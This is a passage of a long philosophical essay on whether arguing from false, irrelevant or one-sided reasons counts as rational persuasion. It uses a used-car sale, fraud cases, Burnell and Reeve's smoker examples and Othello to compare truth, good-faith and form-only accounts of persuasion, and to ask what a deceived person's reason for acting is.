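# Persuasion by false or merely apparent reasons

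## What is rational persuasion, and in what ways can a reason be false or only apparent?

Rational persuasion means changing another person's belief, intention or action by offering reasons that the person treats as reasons. Philosophers usually contrast it with force, threats and trickery, and regard it as the respectable way for one adult to influence another. But an argument can be faulty, sometimes on purpose. A persuader may argue from a premise he knows is false, or choose true premises to lead his listener to a false conclusion. Philosophers disagree about whether this is still rational persuasion, and about what the listener is doing when she weighs such an argument and acts on it.

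A used-car sale illustrates most of the difficulty. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016) asked people to imagine selling a car that had failed to start twice in the past year and needed a mechanic both times. The car also drives smoothly, and last week it started without trouble at −5°F (about −21°C). A buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. We can add that she needs a car for cold mornings and that the seller wants to argue her into buying this one.

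The seller could tell the buyer about the car's two breakdowns. He could lie that it has never had problems and so will see her through the winter. Or he could truthfully say that it started last week at −5°F and let her infer that it is reliable. If she had only remarked that the car seemed perfect, he could have kept quiet. A seller who says "it has never had problems" may be repeating what the previous owner swore to him, or he may never have opened the service record and not care what is in it. The buyer cannot tell these sellers apart. With any of them, she hears a consideration, finds that it bears on her choice, draws a conclusion and pays.

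### Argument, threat and bribe

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) uses communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication while that person keeps some measure of freedom. A failed effort is therefore only attempted persuasion, and a chance remark that changes someone's mind is not persuasion.

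McKenna borrows four conditions for *rational* persuasion from Mitchell and Douglas (2024). The persuader brings the target to adopt an attitude; he does so only by giving reasons for that attitude; the target adopts it because she recognises at least some of those reasons; and the persuader intends all of this. If a buyer listens to the seller's reasons about the engine but buys because he reminds her of an uncle, the third condition is not met. Writers differ on whether the reasons must also be true, or at least sincerely offered.

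Threats supply reasons too. If a robber will shoot unless you hand over your wallet, you have an excellent reason to hand it over. Mitchell and Douglas therefore exclude influence that works by creating a practical reason for the attitude. A seller who threatens to tell the buyer's employer something embarrassing, or pays her $200 to sign, creates a new fact that gives her a reason to sign, whereas an arguer points to facts that already exist, or pretends to.

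Arguing also differs from simply telling. *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* defines "persuasion via trust" as the case where one person states something and the other believes it because of that statement. The car sale involves both. The buyer cannot check what happened on last year's cold mornings, so she takes the premise on the seller's word and then draws the conclusion herself. She may therefore reason correctly from a false premise.

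### Reasons, arguments and lies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes *normative* reasons, which are facts that count in favour of doing something, from *motivating* reasons, which are the considerations in the light of which a person acts. One consideration can be both. The fact that a sugar tax will reduce child obesity may be a good reason for a finance minister to introduce one, and it may also be the minister's own reason for doing so. If a corrupt minister introduced the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, her motivating reason would differ from the normative reason for the tax.

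They come apart in the car sale as well. If the seller lies, there is no fact that the car has never had problems, so no such fact favours buying it. Yet the trouble-free record is what the buyer has in mind as she signs. It is an *apparent* reason, meaning a consideration that seems to her to be a normative reason, and it is *merely* apparent because it isn't one. What explains the purchase is something else again, the fact that she believes the seller. (Some philosophers refuse to call a falsehood anyone's reason, even a motivating one.)

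Most normative reasons are also only *pro tanto*, meaning they count to some extent but other reasons can outweigh or otherwise defeat them. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but if it will humiliate somebody at the table, that is a reason not to.

Logicians call an argument *valid* if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false, and *sound* if it is valid and all its premises are true.

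Lying is narrower than deceiving. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement that one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that this person believe it to be true. The seller who repeats the previous owner's false story in good faith is therefore not lying. A lie can also turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is with his cousins, but the interrogators catch him in the cemetery.

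To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief, by lying or by any other means. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but it does not deceive. The −5°F reply, if it works, deceives without lying. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, gave this kind of conduct its usual name, "paltering". Rogers and colleagues call the silent seller's conduct "lying by omission", but on the traditional definition he has not lied, because he has made no statement, though he may still have deceived her.

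### Three defects

Suppose the seller wants the buyer to conclude that the car will start all winter. His argument can fail her in three ways.

A reason can have a false premise. A seller might say, "This car has never had problems, and a car that has never had problems will start all winter," when the car has in fact had problems. The argument is valid, so the buyer can't find the error by checking the inference. She would have to check the car's record, which she hasn't seen.

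A premise may be true but irrelevant to the conclusion. A seller might tell a buyer, "This car has heated seats, so it will start on cold mornings." The car does have heated seats, but they have nothing to do with the engine. The buyer has everything she needs to spot this fault, which may matter when someone asks how far she is to blame. Such faults can be harder to see. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025), a chapter on the meaning of manipulation, mentions presenting evidence of a correlation as though it were evidence of a cause.

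A premise may also be true and relevant but one-sided. Suppose the seller says of the car, "It started last week at −5°F." That is some evidence that the car will start in January, so it is a genuine normative reason to buy. But the reason is only pro tanto, and two breakdowns in a year outweigh it, so it only appears to settle the matter. Testing for validity won't expose this, because hardly any argument from evidence is strictly valid, and a further true fact can always overturn such an argument's conclusion. The buyer could examine every word the seller said and find nothing wrong, because he misled her by leaving out the breakdowns.

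### Four states of the persuader

People in very different positions can give the same defective argument, and judges have had to distinguish between them because a finding of fraud depends on it.

The Indiana Supreme Court considered a sale much like this one in *Kesling v. Hubler Nissan, Inc.* (Rush, 2013). Heather Kesling looked at a 1996 Mitsubishi Eclipse, which the salesman had to jump-start. As Rush recounts the evidence most favourable to her, she asked why it idled so roughly, and he told her that it "would just need a tune-up" because it had been sitting for a while. The dealer had taken the car in trade and inspected it only a couple of weeks before. Kesling drove it 44 miles before putting it in storage as undrivable. An expert later reported a loose tie rod and a leaking fuel line that could set the car on fire. The court let her fraud claim go forward because a jury could infer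 that the salesman knew his statements were false. Under Indiana law, "reckless ignorance" of the falsity would also be enough.

The law treats honest error differently from deceit. In 1889 the House of Lords, in *Derry v Peek*, heard a claim against the directors of a tramway company whose prospectus announced a right to run the trams by steam. The right depended on the consent of the Board of Trade, which allowed steam on only parts of the line. The company failed, and a shareholder, Sir Henry Peek, sued for deceit. Lord Halsbury thought the statement untrue and well calculated to mislead. The Lords nevertheless found for the directors, because the directors had honestly believed it. Under the ruling, a person commits fraud by making a false statement knowingly, without believing it, or without caring whether it is true. Having poor grounds for believing the statement may be evidence of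 fraud but does not by itself amount to it.

A careless person who believes what he says is honestly mistaken, however foolish he has been, whereas a person who does not care whether his statement is true either has no view on the matter or ignores the view he has. Peek's lawyers tried to divide the directors along these lines. They argued that Derry had never considered whether the statement was true, and that Wakefield and Wilde knew it was not yet true but expected the consents to come. They admitted that Moore's position was different. The Lords did not accept this reading of the evidence, but it shows how directors could have issued the same sentence in a prospectus with different states of mind.

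Cohen calls this kind of indifference "bullshitting", which means giving reasons without caring whether they are good, though they may happen to be. Cohen also quotes the philosopher Claudia Mills, who says that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", useful for their effect on the listener.

The remaining persuader is the advocate. *Schumpeter's picture of economic and political institutions* describes a lawyer who may deliberately use fallacies before a judge, under conditions that are fair because both know the speech may contain them. This is convincing only as far as the audience does know it, and a juror on her first case may know it less well than a judge. A barrister may know that an argument is bad, be wrong about it, or not care, so advocacy is not quite a state of mind. She differs from the car seller because everyone in the room understands that she is arguing one side.

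| | The premise is false | The premise is true but irrelevant | The premise is true but one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knows of the defect** | The seller paid for both repairs and says the car has never had problems | He plays up the heated seats, well aware that they have no bearing on the engine | He answers the question about problems with the −5°F start |
| **Is honestly mistaken** | He repeats what the previous owner swore to | He thinks heated seats come only with a cold-weather engine | He reports the cold start and has never heard of the breakdowns |
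| **Does not care** | He says "never had problems" without opening the service record | He reels off whatever features seem to please her | He reads out the first good entry in the record and stops there |
| **Argues a brief in an open role** | Counsel builds on a witness's testimony that is in fact false | Counsel tries a sophism on a judge who is watching for them | Counsel presents one side's evidence and leaves the rest to the opponent |

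The table has no place for someone like Ibbieta, who thinks he is offering a falsehood and is offering the truth.

Every buyer knows that a car seller wants to sell, and the Kesling opinion suggests that he counts as an advocate for some purposes. The dealer had advertised the Eclipse as a "Sporty Car at a Great Value Price", and Rush called this textbook puffery, an opinion that no reasonable buyer would take as a statement about the car's condition. An earlier Indiana case about contaminated watermelon seeds made the same distinction, treating "top quality" as sales talk but holding that "high vitality, vigor and germination" could count as a promise about how the seeds would perform. The seller's known interest excuses boasting but not a false answer to a direct question. Once a buyer asks about the condition of the goods, Indiana law requires the seller to disclose every problem connected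 with what she asked. The −5°F reply would seem to break that rule too.

### Why the label matters

Many writers treat rational persuasion as the innocent kind of influence, so whatever counts as rational persuasion is presumed acceptable. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* describes the dominant scheme in bioethics, in which persuasion works by reason and argument, coercion works by force, and manipulation is everything in between. Whether lying can count as persuasion depends on how persuasion is defined. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress say that a persuaded person comes to believe something "through the merit of reasons another person advances". A lie has no merit as a reason, so their definition excludes a seller's lies, though the looser wording, "by reason and argument", might well include them.

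The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports that medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, so whether persuasion by false reasons counts as manipulation has practical consequences. Suppose a surgeon uses invented survival figures to argue a patient into an operation. If that is manipulation, this alone puts the patient's consent in doubt. If it is rational persuasion, a critic has to object on other grounds. Such grounds exist, but the surgeon's conduct would still be easier to defend than it should be.

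Cohen locates manipulation in relation to rational persuasion, deception and coercion. A seller who argues from a lie seems to be engaged in both rational persuasion and deception. McKenna gives a similar example of a historian who sets out facts in a neutral tone but chooses only those that flatter his hero. McKenna allows that this may be rational persuasion but still calls it manipulative, and perhaps even deceptive. Mitchell and Douglas go further and argue that rational persuasion can be wrong even when the reasons are true.

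The car sale raises the questions of whether the seller is engaged in rational persuasion and whether the buyer is deliberating on reasons. McKenna gives grounds for keeping these separate. Even on an account where a nearly wordless film about factory farms isn't rational persuasion, a viewer who changes her mind because of what it shows may be responding perfectly rationally. In the car sale, the liar and the seller who trusted the previous owner tell the buyer the same thing. On the face of it, she reasons equally well in both cases, though the sellers have done very different things. Kesling reasoned from what the salesman told her. She testified that she offered less than the asking price because he had said the car needed a tune-up.

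## Does persuasion require true reasons, an honest speaker, or neither?

Suppose the salesman in the Kesling case knew that the Eclipse needed far more than a tune-up. Whether he rationally persuaded Heather Kesling that a tune-up would do depends on what rational persuasion requires. Some writers accept a *truth condition*, which requires that his reasons be facts and actually support the conclusion. Others accept a *good-faith condition*, which requires that he believe his reasons are true and good, even if he is wrong. The *form-only view* requires only that he offer considerations as reasons and that she accept them as reasons, whatever their quality and whatever he believes.

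An honest expert with accurate figures passes all these tests. To see where the views differ, we need to consider honest people with false information and dishonest people who happen to say something true.

### True reasons

Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, base their account on true reasons. McKenna borrows their four conditions: the persuader changes the target's attitude, does so only by giving reasons, succeeds because the target recognises at least some of them, and intends all of this. A hypnotist doesn't qualify, because he gives no reasons.

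They use "reason" to mean a normative reason, so a falsehood cannot be one. For example, someone who gets a person to intend to drink a glass of deadly poison by saying it is just water has given them no reason to drink it, because it isn't water. Likewise, neither the car seller who denies the breakdowns nor the one who talks up the heated seats gives the buyer a reason to buy. The −5°F start is a reason, though a weak one.

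Mitchell and Douglas present their four conditions as sufficient for rational persuasion. They find it plausible that the conditions are also necessary but do not argue for this, so their definition leaves open whether a liar can rationally persuade someone. Their caution makes sense because they want to show that rational persuasion can be morally wrong. For that they need examples that nobody could dismiss as not really rational persuasion, so they set the bar high. In the poison case, then, the poisoner gives no reason in their sense, but he may still rationally persuade in some wider sense. McKenna presents the same four conditions as a definition and explains several of them as requirements. Read this way, the conditions make true reasons necessary and exclude anyone who persuades even partly by lying.

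A footnote about testimony in Mitchell and Douglas complicates the poison case. They allow a persuader to create evidence by speaking. When a known expert in meteorology declares that it will rain tomorrow, her declaration is itself evidence of rain, and she may well be engaged in rational persuasion. But a trusted host who hands over the poison and calls it water has also made a declaration, and a trusted host's word is normally good evidence of what is in a glass. He seems to have given his guest a reason to *believe* that the glass holds water, though no reason to *drink* it, and Mitchell and Douglas discuss only the drinking. A defender of the truth condition could reply that this host would have said "water" whatever was in the glass, so his word is no evidence at all. But the guest cannot know that, and people ordinarily allow that evidence can mislead. Without some rule about when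 a lie counts as evidence, the truth condition excludes liars more clearly when they are trying to get someone to act than when they are trying to get someone to believe something.

The political scientist Robert Dahl also tied rational persuasion to truth. He ranked the ways of influencing people from best to worst, with rational persuasion at the top and "manipulative persuasion" a step below. According to Wikipedia's *Robert A. Dahl*, rational persuasion meant telling the truth and explaining why someone should do something, as when a doctor convinces a patient to stop smoking. But "telling the truth" can mean saying what is so or saying what you believe. A doctor who honestly passes on a wrong figure does only the second, and the summary doesn't make clear whether that still counts as rational persuasion.

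On any reading, true reasons do not guarantee a true conclusion. Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, replies to Mitchell and Douglas with the example of someone who looks online for a healthier diet. Two camps cite scientific studies but recommend watching different blood markers. The searcher cannot judge which evidence is stronger and may follow whichever camp she reads first. Both camps offer her real evidence, so either could rationally persuade her under the four conditions, although they recommend radically different diets. Mitchell and Douglas accept results like this. They even count it as rational persuasion when someone uses only true statements to convince a man that a closed shop is open.

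The truth condition has more trouble with honest error. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued from the way the ground gets warmer with depth that the Earth's crust had solidified between 20 million and 400 million years ago. He assumed that heat reached the surface only by conduction through solid rock, and that nothing inside the Earth was producing more of it. Both assumptions were wrong, and the planet is about 4.5 billion years old. Many geologists shortened their own estimates to fit his. This looks like a clear case of rational persuasion, since Kelvin presented measurements and a calculation, and his colleagues followed the reasoning and changed their minds. Yet on the truth condition he did not rationally persuade them, even though his temperature readings were facts. The persuader must bring about the change *only* by giving reasons, and Kelvin brought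 it about partly through false assumptions.

This is not a problem for Mitchell and Douglas, who never said that their conditions were necessary. Someone who does think so has to say that Kelvin tried to rationally persuade the geologists and failed without anybody noticing. That is not absurd, since people also sincerely say that they know something when it later turns out that they didn't. But it means that nobody present could have told whether rational persuasion was happening, and it puts Kelvin in the same class as a fraud who makes up his thermometer readings.

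The defender can use the fourth condition to distinguish Kelvin from the fraud again. Kelvin intended to give reasons, meaning facts that supported his conclusion, and the fraud did not. But Pablo Ibbieta, the prisoner in Sartre's story whose lie turns out to be true, seems to fail the fourth condition as well. He gives his interrogators an excellent reason to search the cemetery, but he intends only to tell them a falsehood. Mitchell and Douglas's conditions do not mention sincerity, but a persuader who thinks his own premises are false will have difficulty meeting them.

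### An honest persuader

The political scientists Burnell and Reeve (1984), in *Persuasion as a Political Concept*, make honesty the central requirement of persuasion and do not require the reasons to be true. They model their definition on Dahl's account of power, in which A has power over B to the extent that A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. In persuasion, A gets B to do, believe, accept or reject something that B otherwise would not, by showing B reasons or the consequences of B's alternatives. They call this "persuasion", but because they insist that it must work through the target's own reasoning, they are discussing what other writers call rational persuasion.

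Burnell and Reeve also require good faith. The persuader must regard his reasons as good ones for someone in the target's position, though he needn't act on them himself. An old smoker can persuade a young one to quit while he goes on smoking, and a Labour voter can persuade someone of a different class that her interests lie with the Conservatives. The persuader should also be willing in principle to answer the target's doubts, share any of his own, and accept that he might be the one to change his mind. If he knows that the information behind his reasons is false, Burnell and Reeve no longer count what he is doing as persuasion.

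They test the idea on a smoker whose friend tells her about a televised lecture in which the President of the Royal College of Surgeons warned people how dangerous cigarettes are. She gives up smoking in all four versions of the case.

- The friend reports the lecture accurately, and its arguments impress her.
- The friend misremembers the figures and so exaggerates them. She would not have given up if he had reported them correctly.
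- The friend deliberately distorts the figures, because he is worried about her and wants her to stop.
- The friend reports the lecture accurately, but she mishears or misunderstands the figures. She would not have given up if she had taken them in correctly.

Burnell and Reeve count only the deliberate distortion as manipulation and the other cases as persuasion. Neither falsity nor harm can explain this distinction. The friend with the bad memory might have given exactly the same false figures as the friend who distorted them, and the friend who distorts them is trying to save the smoker's health and perhaps succeeds. Burnell and Reeve are arguing against another political scientist, Alan Ware, who held that the victim of manipulation does not know or does not understand how the manipulator is affecting her choices. But the smoker understands no more about what is going on when her friend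 misremembers, or when she mishears him, than when he lies, because in each case she thinks the wrong figures are right.

The remaining factor is how the friend means to affect her. The friend who distorts the figures has chosen to influence her with numbers he knows are wrong, and he uses a surgeon's authority to support them. Burnell and Reeve defend this point by arguing that she would react differently to learning that he had lied about the figures than to learning that he had misremembered them.

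Burnell and Reeve credit the philosopher Stanley Benn's "Freedom and Persuasion" (1967) with already using good faith to separate persuasion from manipulation, and they describe it as an exception to the general neglect of persuasion as a political method. Robert Goodin's *Manipulatory Politics* (1980) defines manipulation as deceptive influence, and Burnell and Reeve take this to imply that persuasion involves good faith.

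The point about discovery doesn't show that the friend failed to persuade the smoker. She would be angry to learn that he had lied, but she might be angry about the lie and still agree that he persuaded her. For example, she could naturally complain, "You talked me into it with made-up numbers."

Burnell and Reeve have a better argument, based on what persuading is. They write that when we persuade someone, we share reasons with him, or try to. In the standard case A has a reason, B comes to see its force, and afterwards they both have it. A liar can't share reasons in this way, because he doesn't have the reason he gives. The friend who inflates the figures for the smoker doesn't regard the inflated figures as a reason for anything, and he would reject such a reason if someone offered it to him.

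This argument casts doubt on one of their own verdicts, though. When the smoker mishears her friend's accurate report, he has spoken in good faith, but they share very little, because she stops smoking over a figure he never gave. Mitchell and Douglas's conditions also give a doubtful result here. The friend gives her a real reason, but she does not act on it unless we describe it loosely as "smoking is dangerous". She recognised that much, but that alone would not have made her quit.

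Critics often object that good faith can't be observed. Burnell and Reeve admit that the notion makes analysts uncomfortable and is difficult to specify and observe, but they answer that it marks the difference that the people involved have in mind. The alternatives are arguably not much easier to apply. Kelvin's audience, for example, could not see that his assumptions were false. Even the line between persuading and threatening can depend on what the speaker intends and controls. Burnell and Reeve imagine a minister who says that a pay rise in a nationalised industry will cost jobs. He may present this as a forecast, but the workers may hear a threat, since the jobs will go only if the government refuses to increase its subsidy. Courts also have to decide what speakers believed, as in the claims against the tramway directors and Kesling's dealer. They sometimes get it wrong because belief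 is hard to prove, but there is still a fact about what the speaker believed.

Advocates are harder to deal with. Burnell and Reeve themselves note that friends sometimes play devil's advocate and that barristers do not always believe in their clients' cases. They say the solution lies in the good-faith condition, which they promise to explore further, but there they discuss smokers and never return to barristers.

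Part of an answer follows from what Burnell and Reeve say. They ask the persuader to regard his *reasons* as good, which is different from believing his conclusion. A barrister may privately think that her client is guilty and still think that a witness who places him elsewhere gives the jury a real reason for doubt, though she believes something else outweighs it. Burnell and Reeve also say that good faith rules out "the wilful denial of partiality", and she doesn't deny hers, since the whole court knows whose side she is on. But they also require a persuader to be willing to share his doubts, and a barrister can't very well tell the jury that she thinks her client did it. And if she uses an argument that she knows to be fallacious, she doesn't regard her reasons as good and so fails that condition, however fair the trial. The political theorist Gerry Mackie, explaining Jürgen Habermas's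 distinction between convincing people by argument and moving them by threats or rewards, contrasts saying something because one believes it with saying it merely because someone else makes one say it. The barrister is somewhere in between, since nobody forces her to speak, but she would not be saying these things if her client had hired somebody else.

The devil's advocate is often an easier case, because he may not want to change anybody's mind. If a friend attacks your plan only to see whether you can defend it, his objection may convince you to give it up even though he wasn't trying to persuade you.

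A speaker may also not care whether what he says is true. A car seller who says the car has never had problems, without opening the service record, does not know that his claim is false. If bad faith means using information that one knows to be false, he is not acting in bad faith. But Burnell and Reeve also state the condition positively, requiring the persuader to regard his reasons as good. The seller fails this version because he has no view about whether his reason is good. The positive version fits their argument better, since a speaker with no view about a reason has no more to share than a liar has.

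It also makes the good-faith condition quite demanding. Mitchell and Douglas describe the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who finds out what most voters want, argues for it, and makes promises to match. He cares about it only as a way of getting into office and staying there, but he keeps every promise. If his arguments are good, he can satisfy a bare truth condition. But if he has never asked himself whether they are good, he fails the good-faith condition. On that view, he did not persuade the voters who accepted his arguments, even though they got what he promised.

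### Offering reasons is enough

In ordinary English, a speaker can persuade someone by lying. "He persuaded her that the car had never had problems" doesn't become false, or even odd, when we learn that he was lying. By contrast, Burnell and Reeve point out that the word is ironic when gangsters in films "persuade" each other with threats. The irony depends on the audience knowing that threatening is not persuading. If lying and persuading excluded each other, we would expect similar irony in saying that a salesman persuaded a customer with a lie, but there is none.

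*Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* defines persuasion in line with this usage. A persuades B of a proposition by a verbal act if, and only if, A performs the act and B believes the proposition because of it. The belief must come from the content of the words, not merely their sound. The definition does not mention truth or honesty, which suits its purpose of describing how people form beliefs rather than how they acquire knowledge. It is wider than the form-only view, since it also covers a person who believes a bare statement because she trusts the speaker. An account of *rational* persuasion would also require that A offer something as a reason and that B accept the conclusion for that reason.

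Burnell and Reeve reject the form-only view for the active verb, but their discussion of how "persuade" is used gives that view some support. They ask whether "persuasion" names a process or a success. Torture is torture whether or not the victim talks, but they think coercion that fails is only attempted coercion. Persuasion falls between the two. They imagine a minister who urges a union's leaders to call off a strike, using arguments they have all heard before. The strike goes ahead, so he did not persuade them. Yet the leaders may have found him very persuasive, whereas it would be strange to say that someone was very coercive but failed to coerce anybody.

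A persuader can also succeed in two ways, by getting the target to accept his reasons as good or by getting her to act on them. A smoker may accept every argument against cigarettes and keep smoking. Conversely, someone may agree to do something against her better judgement.

The lying friend has presented reasons and had both kinds of success, since the smoker accepts them and stops smoking. If he has not persuaded her, this can only be because of his state of mind as he spoke.

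Burnell and Reeve also distinguish the active "A persuaded B" from the passive "B was persuaded". In one of their examples, a minister tries to stop a strike by water workers by pointing out that only 64 per cent of them voted for it, when the union's rules require 66. A member who had been undecided is so impressed by the size of the majority that he joins the strike. The minister didn't persuade him to strike, but he was persuaded by the minister's figures. In another example, there is no persuader. The chairman of the National Coal Board sees that British Leyland, the car maker, avoided an all-out strike by closing its plants a few at a time, and he decides to close his pits in the same way. He was persuaded by an example that nobody set for his benefit. Burnell and Reeve say that his beliefs about why the tactic worked may be true or false.

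So the passive requires that someone come to have reasons, though these can evidently be mistaken. It can't require an honest persuader, because there may not be a persuader. By Burnell and Reeve's own test, then, the smoker whose friend lied to her was also persuaded, although they do not draw this conclusion. She came to have reasons, thought about them and changed her behaviour, even though her friend manipulated her. The distinction between the passive and the active also helps with the misheard report. It sounds right to say that she was persuaded, but less clearly right to say that her friend persuaded her, since he never uttered the figure that moved her.

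A supporter of the form-only view would object that if she was persuaded, and her friend supplied the figures in order to persuade her, then he persuaded her. This objection has a good answer in the water workers' case, because the minister wanted the opposite result. But the lying friend got the result he wanted, in the way he intended. "He persuaded her" is therefore true unless good faith is a separate requirement, and the grammar alone doesn't show that it is.

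Other writers use "persuasion" even more broadly. *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* describes a kind of persuasion in rhetoric that wins over an audience by non-transparent methods, including manipulation. Dahl's term "manipulative persuasion" also treats persuasion as the general category and marks the bad kind with an adjective. By contrast, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* lists persuasion with coercion, deception and nudging as concepts that are close to manipulation and need to be distinguished. Godber and Origgi (2023), in *Telling Propaganda from Legitimate Political Persuasion*, use the adjective "legitimate" for the kind of persuasion that a healthy democracy depends on. The disagreement is partly just about whether the moral judgement belongs in the meaning of "persuasion" or in an adjective added to it.

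Usage alone can't support the form-only view, because it counts too many things as persuasion. Burnell and Reeve note that the *Oxford English Dictionary* includes "the presenting of inducements" under persuasion. By that definition, a seller who pays the buyer $200 to sign has persuaded her. The form-only view excludes him, so it needs a principle besides usage. The best candidate is that persuasion has to go through the target's reasoning, which Burnell and Reeve use to separate persuasion from influence in general. An advertisement can influence you without your knowing it, they say, but it can't persuade you that way. A lie can meet this requirement, because a buyer who is falsely told that the car has never had problems knows what she has heard and why it matters to her.

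Critics object that counting deception as persuasion strips persuasion of its moral standing. People who condemn intimidation on a picket line generally accept peaceful persuasion there. Dahl thought that leaders in more democratic systems rely more on persuasion and less on coercion, and the political theorist Bernard Crick identified politics with persuasion as opposed to force. These contrasts would mean little if a government that lied skillfully to its citizens could also claim to rule by persuasion.

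One reply is that calling something persuasion never implied that it was innocent. Mitchell and Douglas's conditions for persuasion are about as strict as any, yet they still find wrongful cases that meet them. In one, a woman has just learned that she is pregnant and is unsure whether to have an abortion. An acquaintance immediately presses her with excellent but unsolicited reasons for one of the options. Every reason may be true and sincerely meant, but the acquaintance may still be doing wrong, because the decision is none of the acquaintance's business and the woman has no time to think it through for herself. If giving honest and accurate reasons can be wrongful persuasion, there is little problem in saying that giving dishonest ones can be too.

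Another reply is that a term of praise is poorly suited to description. The political theorist Felix Oppenheim rejected definitions of political concepts that rely on normative assumptions. Burnell and Reeve, who share some of this worry, warn that a vague category with a good reputation is open to ideological use. They quote Mao Zedong's claim that persuasion, not compulsion, is the only way to convince people. If persuasion is honest by definition, anyone who calls his methods persuasion has already claimed to be honest, and his critics have to argue about the word before they can discuss what he did.

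Neither reply fully answers the objection. Moral standing can mean a presumption of innocence rather than a guarantee, and it is reasonable to presume that someone who gives reasons he believes is treating his listener decently, but not that someone who makes up his reasons is. We can therefore keep the presumption only if we use "persuasion" narrowly, to exclude made-up reasons. The danger is using the word broadly and keeping the presumption anyway, as the surgeon with the invented survival figures would if he defended himself by saying that he had only reasoned with his patient.

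The truth condition is the weakest of the three ways to decide which acts count as rational persuasion. It distinguishes between two friends who behaved equally well, and it groups a man with a poor memory with a liar. The good-faith condition better explains why people think well of persuasion. The form-only view is closer to how people talk about persuasion, and it fits more easily with the target's experience, since an honest mistake and a lie can look the same to the target. The table shows whether, on each view, the persuader rationally persuades the target. The truth column treats true and supporting reasons as necessary.

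| Case | Truth condition | Good-faith condition | Form-only view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend reports the surgeon's figures accurately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The friend misremembers the figures | No, since the figures he gives are wrong | Yes | Yes |
| The friend distorts the figures out of concern | No | No, this is manipulation | Yes |
| The smoker mishears an accurate report | Doubtful, since she acts on a figure he never gave | Yes, according to Burnell and Reeve | Doubtful, for the same reason |
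| The host knowingly calls poison water | No, at least as regards drinking it | No | Yes |
| Kelvin argues honestly from false assumptions | No, he only tries to | Yes | Yes |
| Ibbieta means to lie and tells the truth | Yes if a true reason is enough, no if he must also intend to give one | No | Yes |
| The seller says "never had problems" without checking, and is wrong | No | No, since he has no view about whether his reason is good | Yes |
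| The barrister offers true evidence for a client she thinks guilty | Yes | Yes if she thinks the evidence is a real reason, but doubtful if she must share her doubts | Yes |
| The politician gives good arguments and cares only about office | Yes | No, if he has no view about whether they are good | Yes |

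## When the premise is false, what is the deceived person's reason for acting?

On the form-only view, the friend who makes up figures about smoking has rationally persuaded the smoker if she quits for the reason he offers. But his figures are false, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can act for a reason that is not true. If nobody can, the smoker acted on something that only looked to her like a reason.

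Philosophers often discuss the problem using Shakespeare's *Othello*. Othello kills his wife, Desdemona, because Iago has falsely convinced him that she is unfaithful. Iago invents some of the evidence and stages the rest, arranging for Desdemona's handkerchief to turn up with her supposed lover, Cassio. If asked for his reason just before the killing, Othello would have said that she had been unfaithful. Was that his reason, even though it was false?

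Othello is also wrong about what adultery would justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets this mistake aside because the puzzle would be the same if he had left Desdemona instead of killing her.

### Three questions about the killing

Alvarez (2018), in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, adds *explanatory* reasons to normative and motivating ones. Explanatory reasons are facts that let us understand why someone acted. She thinks of the three as roles rather than kinds of thing, so one fact can fill all of them. For example, Ada goes into college on a Saturday because there is an important lecture. That fact favours her going, is what she has in mind when she goes, and explains why she goes.

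Something can also help explain why a person acts without being the person's reason for acting. The fact that Ada *knows* about the lecture helps explain why she goes, but that fact isn't her reason for going. *Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'* (Alvarez 2008) gives the example of Arthur, who shouts at a traffic warden because he is angry. His anger is the reason why he shouts, but he doesn't treat it as a point in favour of shouting.

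We can therefore ask three questions about Othello: what favoured killing Desdemona, what explains why he killed her, and what he took to favour killing her. Nothing favoured it. The fact that he believed she was unfaithful explains why he did it. Her unfaithfulness can't explain it, because there was none, and most philosophers think that only something that is the case can explain anything. As Drake (2017) puts it in *The (Ir)relevance of Truth to Rationality*, a flying baseball can't explain a broken window if there was no flying baseball. What Othello took to favour the killing was that she had been unfaithful.

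This settles part of the dispute. If one person says Othello's reason was that he believed Desdemona was unfaithful, and another says his reason was that she *was* unfaithful, they may be answering different questions, the first explaining the killing and the second describing what moved him. It is still disputed whether something false can be a motivating reason.

The word "belief" makes it easy to confuse two different reasons, because "Othello's belief" can mean either his believing something or what he believes. His believing is a fact about Othello, while what he believes is a false claim about Desdemona. So "his reason was his belief" could refer to either.

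### His believing that she is unfaithful

According to *psychologism*, a person's motivating reasons are their mental states, or facts about those states. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the classic statement in 1963, describing a person's reason as a desire paired with a belief. Othello, for example, wants to defend his honour and believes that Desdemona has been unfaithful and that his honour therefore demands her death.

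One argument for psychologism is that a reason has to be able to move someone. An affair that Othello never heard about would not have moved him, so it seems his reason must be something in his mind. Another argument, which Stout (2009) sets out in order to attack it in *Was Sally's reason for running from the bear...*, starts from cases where the person is mistaken. Sally runs because she thinks a bear is chasing her. If there is no bear, her reason can't be that a bear is chasing her, so it must be that she thinks one is. But her reason shouldn't depend on whether she is right. So even when a bear is chasing her, her reason is only that she thinks one is. By the same argument, even if Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello's reason would have been that he believed she was.

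Alvarez answers the first argument with an analogy. You can't pay with money you don't have, but you pay with the money, not with your having it. Likewise, Othello has to believe something before it can motivate him, but it doesn't follow that he acts on his believing it.

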